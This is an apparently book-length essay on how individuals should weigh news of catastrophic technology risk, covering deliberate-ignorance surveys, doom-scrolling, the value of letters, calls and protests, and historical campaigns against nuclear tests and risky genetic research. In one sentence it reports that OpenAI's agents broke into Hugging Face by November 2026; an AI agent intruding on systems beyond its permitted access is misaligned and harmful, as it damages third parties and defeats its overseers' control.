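In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker model people whose beliefs strike the best balance between pleasant anticipation and good decisions. A little optimism immediately makes people feel better about the future and makes their decisions only slightly worse, so the model predicts that people will be somewhat too optimistic.

In the example, preparing makes sense above a probability of about 8%. Someone who believes 9% instead of 10% feels a little better and still prepares. Someone who lets their estimate drift to 5% stops preparing, and their expected loss rises from 9 to 10. If preparing never works, even believing the probability is zero does not raise the expected loss. Few people can decide to believe a comfortable number, but they can avoid articles that would disturb it. The danger is that they will still believe it, and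 so not prepare, when preparing begins to work.

### How many people would rather not know

For *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero commissioned face-to-face interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain to find out how common this preference is. A survey company chose the participants to match each country's population by age, sex, region and size of town. Interviewers asked each person about ten events, five of them bad. These were the German answers to the questions about bad events.

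| Would you want to know today … | No | Uncertain | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| what your partner will die of? | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| what you will die of? | 87.3% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% | none recorded | 13.5% |

The Spanish results were similar. Many people preferred not to know about pleasant things either. About 60% of Germans didn't want to know their Christmas presents in advance, and 40% didn't want to know the sex of their child before birth. Only 1.1% of Germans and 0.6% of Spaniards wanted to know everything the interviewers asked about.

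Some of these answers are surprising because the information would be useful. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero point out that a person who knew when their partner would die could decide how much to save and how to spend their remaining time together. They explain the refusals by anticipated regret. People imagine how they would feel after each possible answer, compare this with not knowing, and avoid the choice that could bring the most regret. So a person who expects news of an early death to hurt more than any other answer could help will decline to hear it.

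This rule takes no account of probability. Someone who follows it could avoid the subject of nuclear war because the worst answer is horrible, however unlikely it is. The same person might choose to learn about it if their greatest regret would be failing to protect their children. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero tested the theory by checking whether people who avoid gambles also avoid knowledge, since both could come from fear of regret. They found a link, but it was small. People who disliked risking a gain were on average 4.0 percentage points more likely to prefer ignorance, and people who disliked risking a loss were 3.2 points more likely.

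The survey is good evidence that wanting not to know is normal, but weaker evidence about how people respond to warnings of catastrophe. None of its ten questions was about a danger that people face together and might prevent. No one can tell a stranger the date of their death, so the answers had no consequences. In studies of real medical tests, typically only 10% to 30% of people at risk refused. The rate may be lower than in the survey partly because the choice was real and partly because people can act on some test results.

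Researchers have proposed so many explanations of deliberate ignorance that Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues titled their account of them *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*. In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel sorted people's reasons for choosing not to know into six groups. The everyday cases of the gene, the baby, the pedestrian and the jury come from Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, and the others are invented.

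| Reason for not knowing | Everyday case | Catastrophic technology risk |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid painful feelings or regret | James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, asked not to learn whether he had a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease | Skipping articles about extinction |
| To keep suspense or surprise | Parents don't ask the sex of their baby | Hardly applies |
| To perform better | An actor doesn't read reviews during a run | A nurse avoids pandemic forecasts before a shift |
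| To gain an advantage | A pedestrian stares at a phone so that others have to step aside | A company doesn't run a test that might force it to stop work |
| To be fair | A jury doesn't hear about earlier convictions | A reader judges an argument before looking up who wrote it |
| To save attention | A commuter reads one newspaper instead of five | A voter checks on AI twice a year |

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero reject the common view that people who don't want to know must be deceiving themselves or shirking a duty. In the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance can be understood as a cultural skill*, Hertwig and Engel argue that people should even learn to choose ignorance in certain areas. That argument fits the nurse and the voter in the table well, but not the company, whose ignorance protects it and leaves everyone else with the danger.

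### When alarm becomes a habit

People can keep reading long after they have stopped learning, though Downs and the economists who study dread treat reading as a way to learn. Valentine, as he is known on LessWrong, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, in 2012, after about a decade of trying to save the world. He left in 2018, and writes in his profile that in 2020 he realised he had been using the fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

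In *Here's the Exit* (2022), Valentine explains how he thinks the addiction works. Someone has a painful feeling that may have nothing to do with AI, and thinking intensely about a terrible danger distracts them from it. The thinking is frightening too, but it doesn't relieve the original pain, so the person keeps returning to the distraction. Valentine compares this to an alcoholic who drinks to escape a feeling of inadequacy. By "getting sober" he means facing the original feeling until the urge to escape it fades, not drifting back to whatever most people believe.

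In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025, Valentine argues that the people around LessWrong have spent about two decades trying to frighten others into action. A friend had compared the site's talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound whose pitch seems to rise forever. Frightening people makes sense in a burning house, Valentine writes, but not in one that is sinking slowly into quicksand, because people can't remain in a state of emergency for decades. They end up exhausted and no safer, and he has seen frightened people excuse deceit because the cause seemed so important.

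He proposed that if things felt much the same in 2028, the community should pause and reconsider its focus on doom. He also wanted the community to describe a future worth aiming for. He pointed out that a toddler holding a toxic marker will give it up more easily for a colourful whisk than for nothing.

Commenters objected to the date. One wrote that many people with fairly short forecasts expected the crucial period to be 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not prove them wrong. Another argued that a quiet few years would show that superintelligence takes longer to build, not that it is safe, and that waiting for it to arrive would be like pulling a trigger to see whether the gun is loaded. A third thought Valentine had the order backwards, and that people should rest now and work harder as the danger approaches. Valentine agreed that would be better, but said he hadn't thought resting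 now was a real option.

His test is now hard to apply because 2028 is unlikely to feel like mid-2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and METR had measured faster progress at Anthropic. The break-in was real, unlike the rise in a Shepard tone, which is an illusion. This doesn't show that any particular person's alarm is proportionate to the danger.

The replies to *Here's the Exit* were more personal. Some commenters recognised themselves in it. One of them thought the advice would once have improved both their health and their work, and still believed that AI might kill everyone. Others said they had never felt that way and still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One complained that Valentine's argument could be used against anything a person cares about, even a baseball team. Another pointed out that people who are still dealing with their fears do plenty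 of good work, and that working through one's traumas can also become a trap.

The critics are right that a person's reasons for being afraid don't settle whether the danger is real. Valentine accepts this, and says people can be right about a danger and still use it to express some other distress. His argument is more useful as a question for readers to ask about themselves. Someone who has read about AI every night for a month can check whether the reading has changed an estimate, a plan or anything they said to a friend. If it hasn't, they could stop for a month and lose very little, however likely they think catastrophe is.

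### What happens if everyone looks away

Staying ignorant can be the best choice for each person and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose a million people could each spend one unit of effort learning enough to press for a good safety law, and each informed person adds benefits worth 5 units, spread evenly over the million. Anyone who learns gets back only five millionths of a unit from their own effort, so each person does better by not learning, whatever the others do. But if everyone learns, each person spends 1 unit and gets 5, while if nobody learns, they all get nothing.

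Downs saw that this helps organised interests. People usually have more at stake in the policies that affect their income than in those that affect what they buy, so producers study a law closely while consumers hardly notice it. An AI company whose next product depends on one clause of a bill will pay someone to read that clause. If voters ignore the subject, legislators will hear mostly from the company.

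A pedestrian looking at a phone can keep walking only because other people are watching where they go. Relying on others can be fair. Airline passengers don't inspect the engines, because mechanics and regulators do that job and a crash would expose their failures. The arrangement works less well when those in charge of safety also profit from taking risks, or when outsiders can't see what they have done. Both are true of AI in 2026, since the companies largely police themselves and Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence. Leaving AI to the experts therefore means trusting a weaker system than airline passengers do.

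But not everybody has to watch all the time. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies: "police patrols", which look for trouble, and "fire alarms", which rely on citizens and interest groups to complain when an agency harms them. They argued that Congress prefers alarms because they take less effort and direct it to the problems voters care about. Similarly, the public can get much of the benefit of studying everything if some people keep watch and many others act when those people raise an alarm.

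Someone who looks away completely won't hear when action is needed, and may miss a vote on whether a high-security laboratory can open in their town. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's theory of anticipated regret predicts that people want to know less about an event as it gets nearer, because news about it arouses stronger feelings. If that holds for catastrophes, many people would stop listening when they had most reason to listen.

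### Keeping a way to be alerted

People can avoid the worst of this by limiting what they read and asking someone to tell them when they can do something. In the example with dread, suppose preparing has a 0.2 chance of starting to work before the disaster, and that the forecast will still be available then.

| What the person does | Expected loss if preparing never works | If preparing works | With a 0.2 chance that it will work |
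|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the subject altogether | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Gets the forecast now | 13 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gets the forecast only after an alert that preparing works | 11 | 7.5 | 10.3 |

The person who waits for an alert does at least as well as the other two in every column. In the last column, though, they do only 0.7 units better than the person who avoids the subject altogether, and weekly calls from a friend with bad news would soon cancel that advantage. Waiting also works only when the alert leaves enough time to act, which rules out shelter from fallout.

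A good alert is about something the person can act on, so they and their friend should agree beforehand on what counts. A bill on which their senator is undecided would qualify, and so would a change that affects whether to retrain or move house. A new estimate from a famous scientist wouldn't, unless it was large enough to change one of those plans. Emergency alerts from the authorities, which most phones receive automatically, can warn of some immediate dangers but won't cover a consultation on laboratory rules.

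Alerts can fail without anyone noticing. The friend may lose interest, or may fall into the kind of habit Valentine describes and treat everything as urgent. Campaign groups have a reason to warn people often and companies have a reason not to warn them at all, so a person who relies on either should also have another source. Valentine's idea of fixing a date in advance helps, because someone who spends an hour on the subject every six months can find out whether their friend has missed anything.

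This arrangement would suit Theusch, who could ask a colleague who follows the trucking business to tell him when a company starts running driverless trucks on his route. It wouldn't suit an engineer at a DNA company, who is one of the people who should be keeping watch. Someone who already lies awake worrying might also do better to read one careful account than to avoid the subject and go on imagining it.

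## How much one person's letter, protest or donation changes

Someone who receives an alert they asked a friend for still has to decide whether to spend an evening writing a letter. Ron Theusch doubts that he can do anything to control AI, while Rob Wiblin thinks even one personal letter is worth writing. Each has a point, because one letter is very unlikely to change anything, but the harm it might help prevent is enormous. To weigh these against each other, a person has to multiply the chance that the letter helps by the size of that harm.

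### A tiny chance of a very large effect

Suppose a million people write to Congress, and their letters raise the chance that a safety law passes by one percentage point. If the law passes, it lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points. All these numbers are invented. Together the letters save

0.01 × 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 1,000 expected lives

so each letter saves 0.001 on average. The likeliest result by far is that the letters save nobody, but there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that they prevent the disaster and save 100 million people.

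GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the best ones save a life for very roughly $5,000. On these numbers, a letter that saves a thousandth of a life does as much good as a $5 donation to one of them. Someone who could earn $20 in the hour it takes to write the letter would do four times as much good by working and donating the money. Changing just one of these numbers can give a very different answer.

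| Change to the example | Expected lives saved per letter | Equivalent donation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | $5 |
| The letters raise the law's chance by only 0.1 points | 0.0001 | 50 cents |
| The law lowers the chance of disaster by a full point | 0.01 | $50 |
| The disaster would kill 1 million people | 0.00001 | 5 cents |
| The disaster would kill 8 billion people | 0.08 | $400 |
| The law raises the chance of disaster by 0.1 points | −0.001 | A loss of $5 |

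Errors in this calculation multiply. If an enthusiast sets each of the three factors ten times too high and a sceptic sets each ten times too low, one answer will be a million times the other, although their guesses could each seem reasonable. Nobody can observe the law's effect on the danger or the number of deaths, so the final figure is only as good as the guesses behind it. The calculation is still useful for finding which guess matters most.

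Whether a law raises or lowers the risk matters more than the size of the change. A law might tie up the careful companies while a careless one overtakes them, or might stop research that a vaccine depends on. Suppose a letter writer thinks there is a 60% chance that the law lowers the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by as much. The expected reduction is 0.02 points, so the letter saves 0.0002 lives on average instead of 0.001. At 50% the letter has no expected benefit, and below that she would do better not to send it. Higher stakes don't make a doubtful law more worth supporting, because they magnify the harm along with the benefit. An evening spent finding out whether the law is any good could be worth more than one spent getting more people to support it.

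### Why the next letter may not have the average effect

The 0.001 in the example is an average, the total effect divided by a million. The effect of the next letter can be much larger or much smaller.

Suppose a senator's staff mention an issue to her once 100 letters about it have arrived. The first 99 letters have no effect on their own, the hundredth gets her attention, and the 101st adds nothing. The average effect of the first 100 letters is a hundredth of the effect of getting her attention, but no single letter has an effect of that size.

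People who write to a senator usually don't know how many others have written. If the staff go back to the senator each time another 100 letters arrive, a writer with no idea of the count has a 1 in 100 chance of completing a batch, so her expected effect equals the average effect per letter. The existence of a threshold therefore doesn't show that one letter is pointless. There is better reason to think so if the writer knows the count is nowhere near the threshold, perhaps because only three people in the state care about the issue, or because 40,000 have already written and the staff mention it only once.

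Votes in Congress have thresholds too, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If a bill has 59, persuading one more senator would overcome the filibuster. If it has 40, the extra vote won't change the result that year, though it may encourage someone to try again. A person who can't reach a threshold alone may be able to do it by persuading others. Getting 60 neighbours to write could produce enough letters for a congressional office to discuss the issue instead of ignoring it.

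### What happens when constituents call

Researchers can measure how contact affects a legislator's vote by having constituents contact some legislators and not others. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, did this in Michigan in 2011, during a coalition's campaign for a law requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. They randomly divided the state's legislators into four groups, balanced for party, chamber and earlier votes. They planned for legislators in one group to receive no calls, and for those in the other three to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls each over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office.

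On the final vote, legislators in the three groups that were due to get calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those in the fourth. The callers hadn't planned to do anything that day, so even contact that takes little effort can make a difference. But Michigan has only 148 legislators, and with a sample that small, the estimate could easily be much too high or too low.

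Legislators who were due to get 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those due to get 22. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most bills that a handful of calls may be enough. If so, each call raised the chance of support by an average of about half a percentage point in the 22-call group and a fifth of a point in the 65-call group, and a 66th call would have added almost nothing. The experiment was too small to show where the effect levelled off, which could have been after the third call or the twentieth.

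An experiment by Bergan suggests that a few emails can change how a legislator votes. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, New Hampshire legislators who received an average of three emails were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for a bill. Each legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may have been a lot.

There are two reasons to expect the true effects to be smaller. Small experiments can detect only large effects, so those that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Legislators also respond to their party, the press, donors and their own opinions, and these influences can't all have effects of 12 or 20 points. Statisticians named this second problem the "piranha problem" because many large fish can't live peacefully in one small tank.

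A call may work by telling a legislator something they didn't know. In 2008, political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session. They gave half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

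Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment and at first concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators who received the results had influenced colleagues with similar views. He then found that his code had mistakenly treated every pair of legislators as equally close in ideology. In his correction, *Information Spillovers* (2016), he accepts that there isn't enough evidence to say that the information spread. The correction doesn't affect the finding about the legislators who received the results.

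But getting legislators to look at information can be difficult. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 US legislators to use a website showing what their constituents thought. Despite repeated reminders, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and those who did were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterwards. The New Mexico legislators, by contrast, received one result, for their own district, on a question they were about to vote on, and a constituent's letter about a particular bill is more like that.

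Expert information from lobbyists did even worse in four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). The researchers worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators face to face on some of 16 bills, and the researchers counted how many of the bills the legislators later co-sponsored. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges and universities sent legislators research about funding and asked them to tweet their support.

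| Experiment | Legislators | Support without the lobbyist's information | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College funding, 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College funding, 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | 196 | 0% | 0% |

None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings on veterans' bills to other legislators, who supported 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators trust staff more than advocates. But two bills that were popular anyway happened to come up unusually often in the staff briefings. After adjusting for that, the staff member's advantage shrinks to 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which could also be chance.

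These experiments are consistent with the one in Michigan, because they tested expert information, while the Michigan callers said only that a voter in the district wanted the bill to pass. In another field experiment, which Camp and colleagues cite, a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents made them more likely to. A truck driver who writes to Congress about AI is probably more persuasive when he writes as a voter than when he tries to sound like an engineer.

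### From a state legislature to Congress

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the Michigan and New Hampshire results to estimate the effect of a message to Congress. Its author, who favours such campaigns, calculates how far each message shifts a vote and how often a shift of that size would change the result. The author then scales the answer up by population and doubles the number of messages needed, because Congress gets more attention than a state legislature. On this model, changing the result of a vote takes 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress.

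In the invented example, a million letters raised the law's chance by one point. If 2.2 million letters changed one result, each letter would be about 45 times as effective as in that example, and would do as much good as a donation of roughly $230. That would make writing worth an hour for almost anyone who thought the law was good. But the model is based on two experiments about ordinary state bills, and its author warns that it applies only to campaigns of a normal size, so organising 2.2 million messages would not guarantee a law.

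The biggest weakness in the comparison is the difference in attention. In 2013 a member of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages and calls a week, so 22 calls over two weeks would have been about 1% of the total. Bergan also expects constituents to have less influence on issues that get more publicity and divide people more sharply. Few journalists covered the anti-bullying bill, and the parties hadn't taken clear positions on it. No experiment has tested what constituents can do when the president, several of the world's richest companies and both parties care about the outcome.

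A proposal to halt the development of superintelligence would be that kind of issue. A letter about a state bill requiring companies to screen DNA orders, or about a modest budget increase for a laboratory regulator, may achieve more because both would be much closer to the Michigan bill.

### What congressional staff report

The figure of over 90% that Wiblin gives in his advice for 80,000 Hours matches a staff survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional offices and teaches citizens how to lobby them. In 2015, 233 House and Senate staff took part, and about 190 answered a question about what would influence an undecided member. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports that 94% of those who answered said a constituent's visit to the Washington office would have some or a lot of influence, and 92% said the same of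 a personal email.

Wiblin quotes the figure correctly, but it combines "some" and "a lot". The Congressional Management Foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011) reports the two separately for a similar 2010 survey, in which 194 staff answered the question.

| Contact with the Washington office | A lot of influence | Some influence |
|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% |
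| Personal letter by post | 20% | 70% |
| Personal email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% |
| Identical form email | 1% | 50% |

In the 2010 survey, nearly half the staff thought a visit could matter a lot, and about a fifth thought so of a personal email or letter. These figures are a fairer summary than the share who saw "some influence". That is a low standard, because half the staff thought even identical emails met it, though many of them suspected that the constituents had never seen those emails.

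The staff answers are more useful for comparing methods than for measuring their effects. Visits come first, and form emails come last by a wide margin. The share of staff who credited form emails with any influence was 51% in 2010 and 56% in 2015. With samples this small, the increase may be due to chance, but it certainly doesn't support the foundation's argument in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* that form emails are becoming less effective.

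The staff who answered may have been polite or mistaken, and they may not be typical, since those who think constituents matter may be more likely to fill in a survey about them. Self-reports can also differ from behaviour, as research on campaign money shows. Fitch and colleagues write that legislators rarely mention donors when they make policy decisions. But in a randomised experiment, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them campaign donors, and told only some of the offices about the donations. Senior policy makers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew about the donations, though the experiment didn't test whether donations changed votes.

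The question also covered only members who hadn't made up their minds. Fitch and colleagues admit that many other factors influence the decisions that make it into "campaign ads and history books". They rightly say that such decisions are a tiny fraction of what Congress does, but a vote on slowing the AI race would be one of them.

Congressional staff may be most reliable about what they would like to receive. In the Congressional Management Foundation's summary of *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017), 91% say it helps to learn how a bill would affect the district or state, but only 9% say constituents often tell them. Personal stories help according to 79%, and 18% say they often receive them. Theusch could tell his member of Congress how driverless trucks would affect drivers around Alden, Minnesota, which an office in Washington would struggle to learn any other way.

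### What the weather reveals about protests

Protests are harder to experiment on, because researchers can't choose at random which towns will have one. A town with a large march probably cared more about the issue to begin with, so its later votes don't show what the march achieved. The economist Andreas Madestam and his colleagues used the weather to get round this. On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the country that drew several hundred thousand people. Fewer people turned up where it rained. The researchers compared rainy counties with dry ones that had been about equally likely to get rain, so luck explained most of the difference in attendance.

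Places with dry weather on the day of the rallies had stronger local Tea Party groups afterwards, more support for the movement's positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. Each extra protester led to well over one extra Republican vote, and around ten by some estimates.

If each of the ten votes has a one in ten million chance of deciding a seat, as in the earlier example of a voter studying the candidates, the protester has a one in a million chance of deciding it. Suppose winning the seat would raise the chance of the safety law by one percentage point. With the invented figures for the law and the disaster, going to the rally saves 0.001 expected lives, the same as the letter. The rally takes a Saturday, while the letter takes an hour, but protesters may make friends and join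 a group that keeps them involved for years.

Joining such a group seems to have mattered in 2009, when the first Tea Party rallies had lasting effects because people who met there went on to organise. Turning up early may therefore be worth more than turning up once a movement is large. Someone who joined the march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 may have added 1% to the crowd. However, Tea Party supporters had a major party to vote for and a lot of sympathetic television coverage. Voters who want slower AI development have no obvious party to choose, and journalists may not notice a march of 100 people. Rain on the day of the rallies could also have affected politics in other ways, such as by keeping people away from other events, though it is hard to see why one day's rain would matter so much 18 months later.

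The political scientist Omar Wasow studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972, comparing peaceful ones with those in which protesters used violence. In counties near peaceful protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Newspapers covered peaceful protests most sympathetically, and wrote about civil rights, when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers, but they wrote about crime and disorder when protesters started the violence.

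Wasow also used rainfall to study the effect of the riots that broke out in many cities in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to win Richard Nixon that year's close presidential election. Even the low end is uncertain, because people in rainy cities may have differed in other ways. But if he is right, the rioters helped to elect a candidate who ran on law and order, a result most of them would have hated.

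Violence doesn't always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on local ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, and found that people who lived near it became more willing to pay for public schools. They studied one city and one kind of spending, while Wasow studied a national election, so both findings may be right. Neither study covers attacks on a named person, and the riots of the 1960s are only a rough guide to the effects of those. People in the AI industry have been attacked, and campaign groups have condemned the attacks, Transformer reported. Someone tempted by violence can't assume it would help even a good cause, and they would have no right to hurt anyone even if it did.

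### What a small donation pays for

A donation has thresholds too. If a campaign group pays an organiser $60,000 a year, a $100 gift covers a little under half a working day. Its effect depends on whether the group would otherwise have cut the organiser's hours or found the $100 elsewhere. If a large funder would have made up the difference, the small donor has in effect given $100 to whatever that funder supports next, which may also be a good cause but may not be the one the donor chose.

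There is very little published evidence of what small donors to AI safety or biosecurity groups have achieved. A group can show that it received donations and held a conference or hired a lobbyist, but that doesn't show that it needed the small gifts to do so, or that its work changed a law. Biosecurity groups also rely heavily on a few large funders, whose grants are much easier to trace than hundreds of small ones. Campaign groups' claims that they are underfunded may be good reasons to give, but they aren't evidence of what donations have achieved.

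The costs in *Writing Your Representatives* can also mislead donors, because they put a price on the time volunteers spend writing and don't show how much cash a group needs. The post estimates that changing the outcome of a bill costs $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress. If the federal figure were a cash cost, $100 would save about 0.17 expected lives in the example with the invented law and disaster, or one for every $580. That would be nearly nine times as good as GiveWell's best charities. A donation can pay someone to recruit letter-writers, but paying for the letters themselves would make them much less convincing.

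A donor can ask a group what it would cut if it raised $20,000 less than planned. A clear answer, such as a part-time organiser in Ohio, shows roughly what the next gifts will pay for. A group that can't answer may not need the money, or may not have thought about it. A pooled fund that publishes its grants shows donors what their money supported, but not which grants it would have made anyway.

Small donations may make more difference in nuclear policy, which has lost a large funder. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the biggest private supporters of work on nuclear weapons, wound down that programme in the early 2020s. Other foundations haven't fully made up the loss, so $100 to a nuclear policy group is now less likely to displace money that would have come anyway.

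## What citizens have achieved against dangerous technologies

Historians can sometimes trace the effect of a campaign, but rarely that of one letter or donation. American non-specialists campaigned against nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s, risky genetic research in the 1970s and the nuclear arms race in the 1980s. Each time, some of what they wanted happened, though not always because of them.

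### Baby teeth and the test ban

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear bombs in the open air. The explosions scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that living things absorb as if it were calcium. Rain washed it onto pasture, cows ate the grass, and the strontium built up in the bones and teeth of children who drank the milk. Scientists could not take bone from healthy children to measure their exposure, but they could test the milk teeth that children lost.

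Scientists and other residents of St. Louis, Missouri, founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in April 1958 to inform the public about fallout. That December, according to the committee's *Baby Tooth Survey*, they began to collect baby teeth. Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the survey. Families mailed each tooth with a card about the child, and laboratory staff measured the strontium-90 in it. *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (The Appendix, 2014) puts the total at more than 250,000 teeth, and *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (St. Louis Beacon, 2008) puts it at more than 300,000. Parents could help without persuading anybody, because each tooth was evidence that scientists couldn't easily get any other way.

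In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Within four years the average amount of strontium-90 in the teeth had halved, according to History News Network.

The Appendix's claim that the survey "ultimately persuaded" President Kennedy to sign the treaty is stronger than the dates support, as is the Beacon's similar claim. The survey's most famous finding is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* lists it among the findings that reached Kennedy and the Senate and led to the treaty. But children start to lose their milk teeth at about six, so nobody could have measured the teeth of children born in 1963 until the end of the decade. In 1963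 the committee had only earlier results, such as the thirty-fold rise since 1951 that the Missouri Encyclopedia mentions.

Kennedy seems to have known about the work. Reiss's son remembers him phoning in the spring of 1962 and asking to speak to her. When Kennedy announced the treaty in July 1963, he spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", though many other scientists had also warned him about fallout.

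Kennedy had other reasons to sign the 1963 test ban treaty. History News Network notes that he was already seeking a ban, and diplomats had been negotiating one since 1958. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. The treaty also limited them little, because they could go on testing underground, and the United States exploded more bombs after it than before. Each side could detect the other's open-air tests from a distance, so they avoided the dispute over inspectors that had blocked a complete ban.

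The survey's part in the Senate's decision is easier to document. Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the survey's results when he testified for the treaty, according to *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) write only that the survey "played a role" in ratification, which fits this evidence. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, so it would probably have passed without the survey.

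The case for the wider campaign is stronger. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave most of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty to the chemist Linus Pauling and two protest groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace. Wiesner had watched the decision from inside the White House and had no obvious reason to flatter them.

### The nuclear freeze

The test ban didn't slow the arms race, and by 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads between them. Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. This "freeze" was easy for voters to understand, and it didn't require either side to stop first.

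Activists put a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It passed, and most of the towns there that voted for Ronald Reagan also voted for the freeze. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982. On 12 June that year, up to a million people gathered in New York's Central Park in the largest political demonstration in American history at the time. Ten states held referendums on the freeze that autumn, and voters approved it in all but Arizona.

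Congress was less enthusiastic. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982. It passed one by 278 to 149 the following May, after adding amendments that would end the freeze if the two countries didn't agree on reductions. The resolution was nonbinding, and within weeks the House also voted money for the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. In 1984 Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

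Neither country adopted the freeze, but Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982. He spoke much more gently about the Soviet Union from January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles.

The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the peace movement much of the credit for this change. He quotes Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, who recalled that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to its weapons budget and its chances in the 1984 election. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), that protest can push American presidents into arms talks by threatening them at elections, strengthening their critics in Congress and supplying ideas to officials who already want to talk.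 His argument explains why Reagan opened talks in 1982 better than it explains the terms of the treaty he signed in 1987.

Other scholars credit Reagan's military build-up, which they think the Soviet Union couldn't afford to match, or Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and made most of the concessions. Reagan also hated nuclear weapons, and wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him depressed. The freeze movement was already shrinking by 1984, so it can't have done much to settle the terms of a treaty three years later. But if Knopf is right, it helped start talks at a time when many of Reagan's advisers didn't want any.

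### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research, new in the 1970s, joins genes from different organisms, often inside bacteria. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for moderately risky experiments of this kind. Two of its biologists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, held crowded public hearings that summer.

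In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it. The city manager then appointed eight residents, none of whom did genetic research, to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital and a former mayor who sold heating oil. They met about twice a week through the autumn and questioned scientists from both sides.

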